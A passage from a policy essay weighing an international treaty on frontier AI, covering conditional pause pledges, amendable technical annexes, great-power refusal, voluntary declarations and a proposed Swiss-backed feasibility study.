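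Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would consider pausing AI development only if their rivals stopped too, on terms everyone could verify. Voluntary promises have not met that condition, and a treaty with inspections is the most obvious way to meet it.

One argument against a binding treaty is that it could set rules too early. If negotiators fixed a limit on computing power in 2027, better algorithms could make it meaningless before the treaty entered into force. Negotiators could reduce this risk by following the Montreal Protocol, putting general duties in the treaty and technical limits in an annex that the parties can change by a vote. But the United States and China would be unlikely to let a majority change the limits on their own companies. If each had a veto, either could block changes, as any state can under the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

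A stronger objection is that great powers may refuse to join. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, an article on a political science blog, cites the European treaty's exemptions to argue that efforts at the UN may not lead to a binding treaty. It compares those efforts with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The comparison is a little harsh, because that treaty requires nuclear-armed states to give up weapons they already have, and an AI treaty could require much less. But Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi, and a treaty on frontier AI would regulate very little without the United States, which hosts most frontier developers.

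Some governments also argue that voluntary texts work better than treaties. The American delegation told the 2021 weapons conference that a non-binding text would clarify what international law requires and promote responsible conduct. Governments can endorse such a text quickly and revise it easily. They can also use it to avoid passing a law, but signing a treaty does not prevent this, since all but one of the European convention's signatories have yet to accept its obligations.

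Switzerland has an option between a declaration and a full negotiation, which is to study whether a treaty is feasible. The Council of Europe's preparatory committee took 15 months to do this, and governments could join the committee without promising to accept the result. If the delegates in Geneva commissioned a similar study, limited to a few undemanding duties such as reporting AI accidents and registering the largest training runs, it could be ready in the autumn of 2028. The American government might still stay away, but the other governments could then decide whether to go ahead without it before they had spent years on a text.
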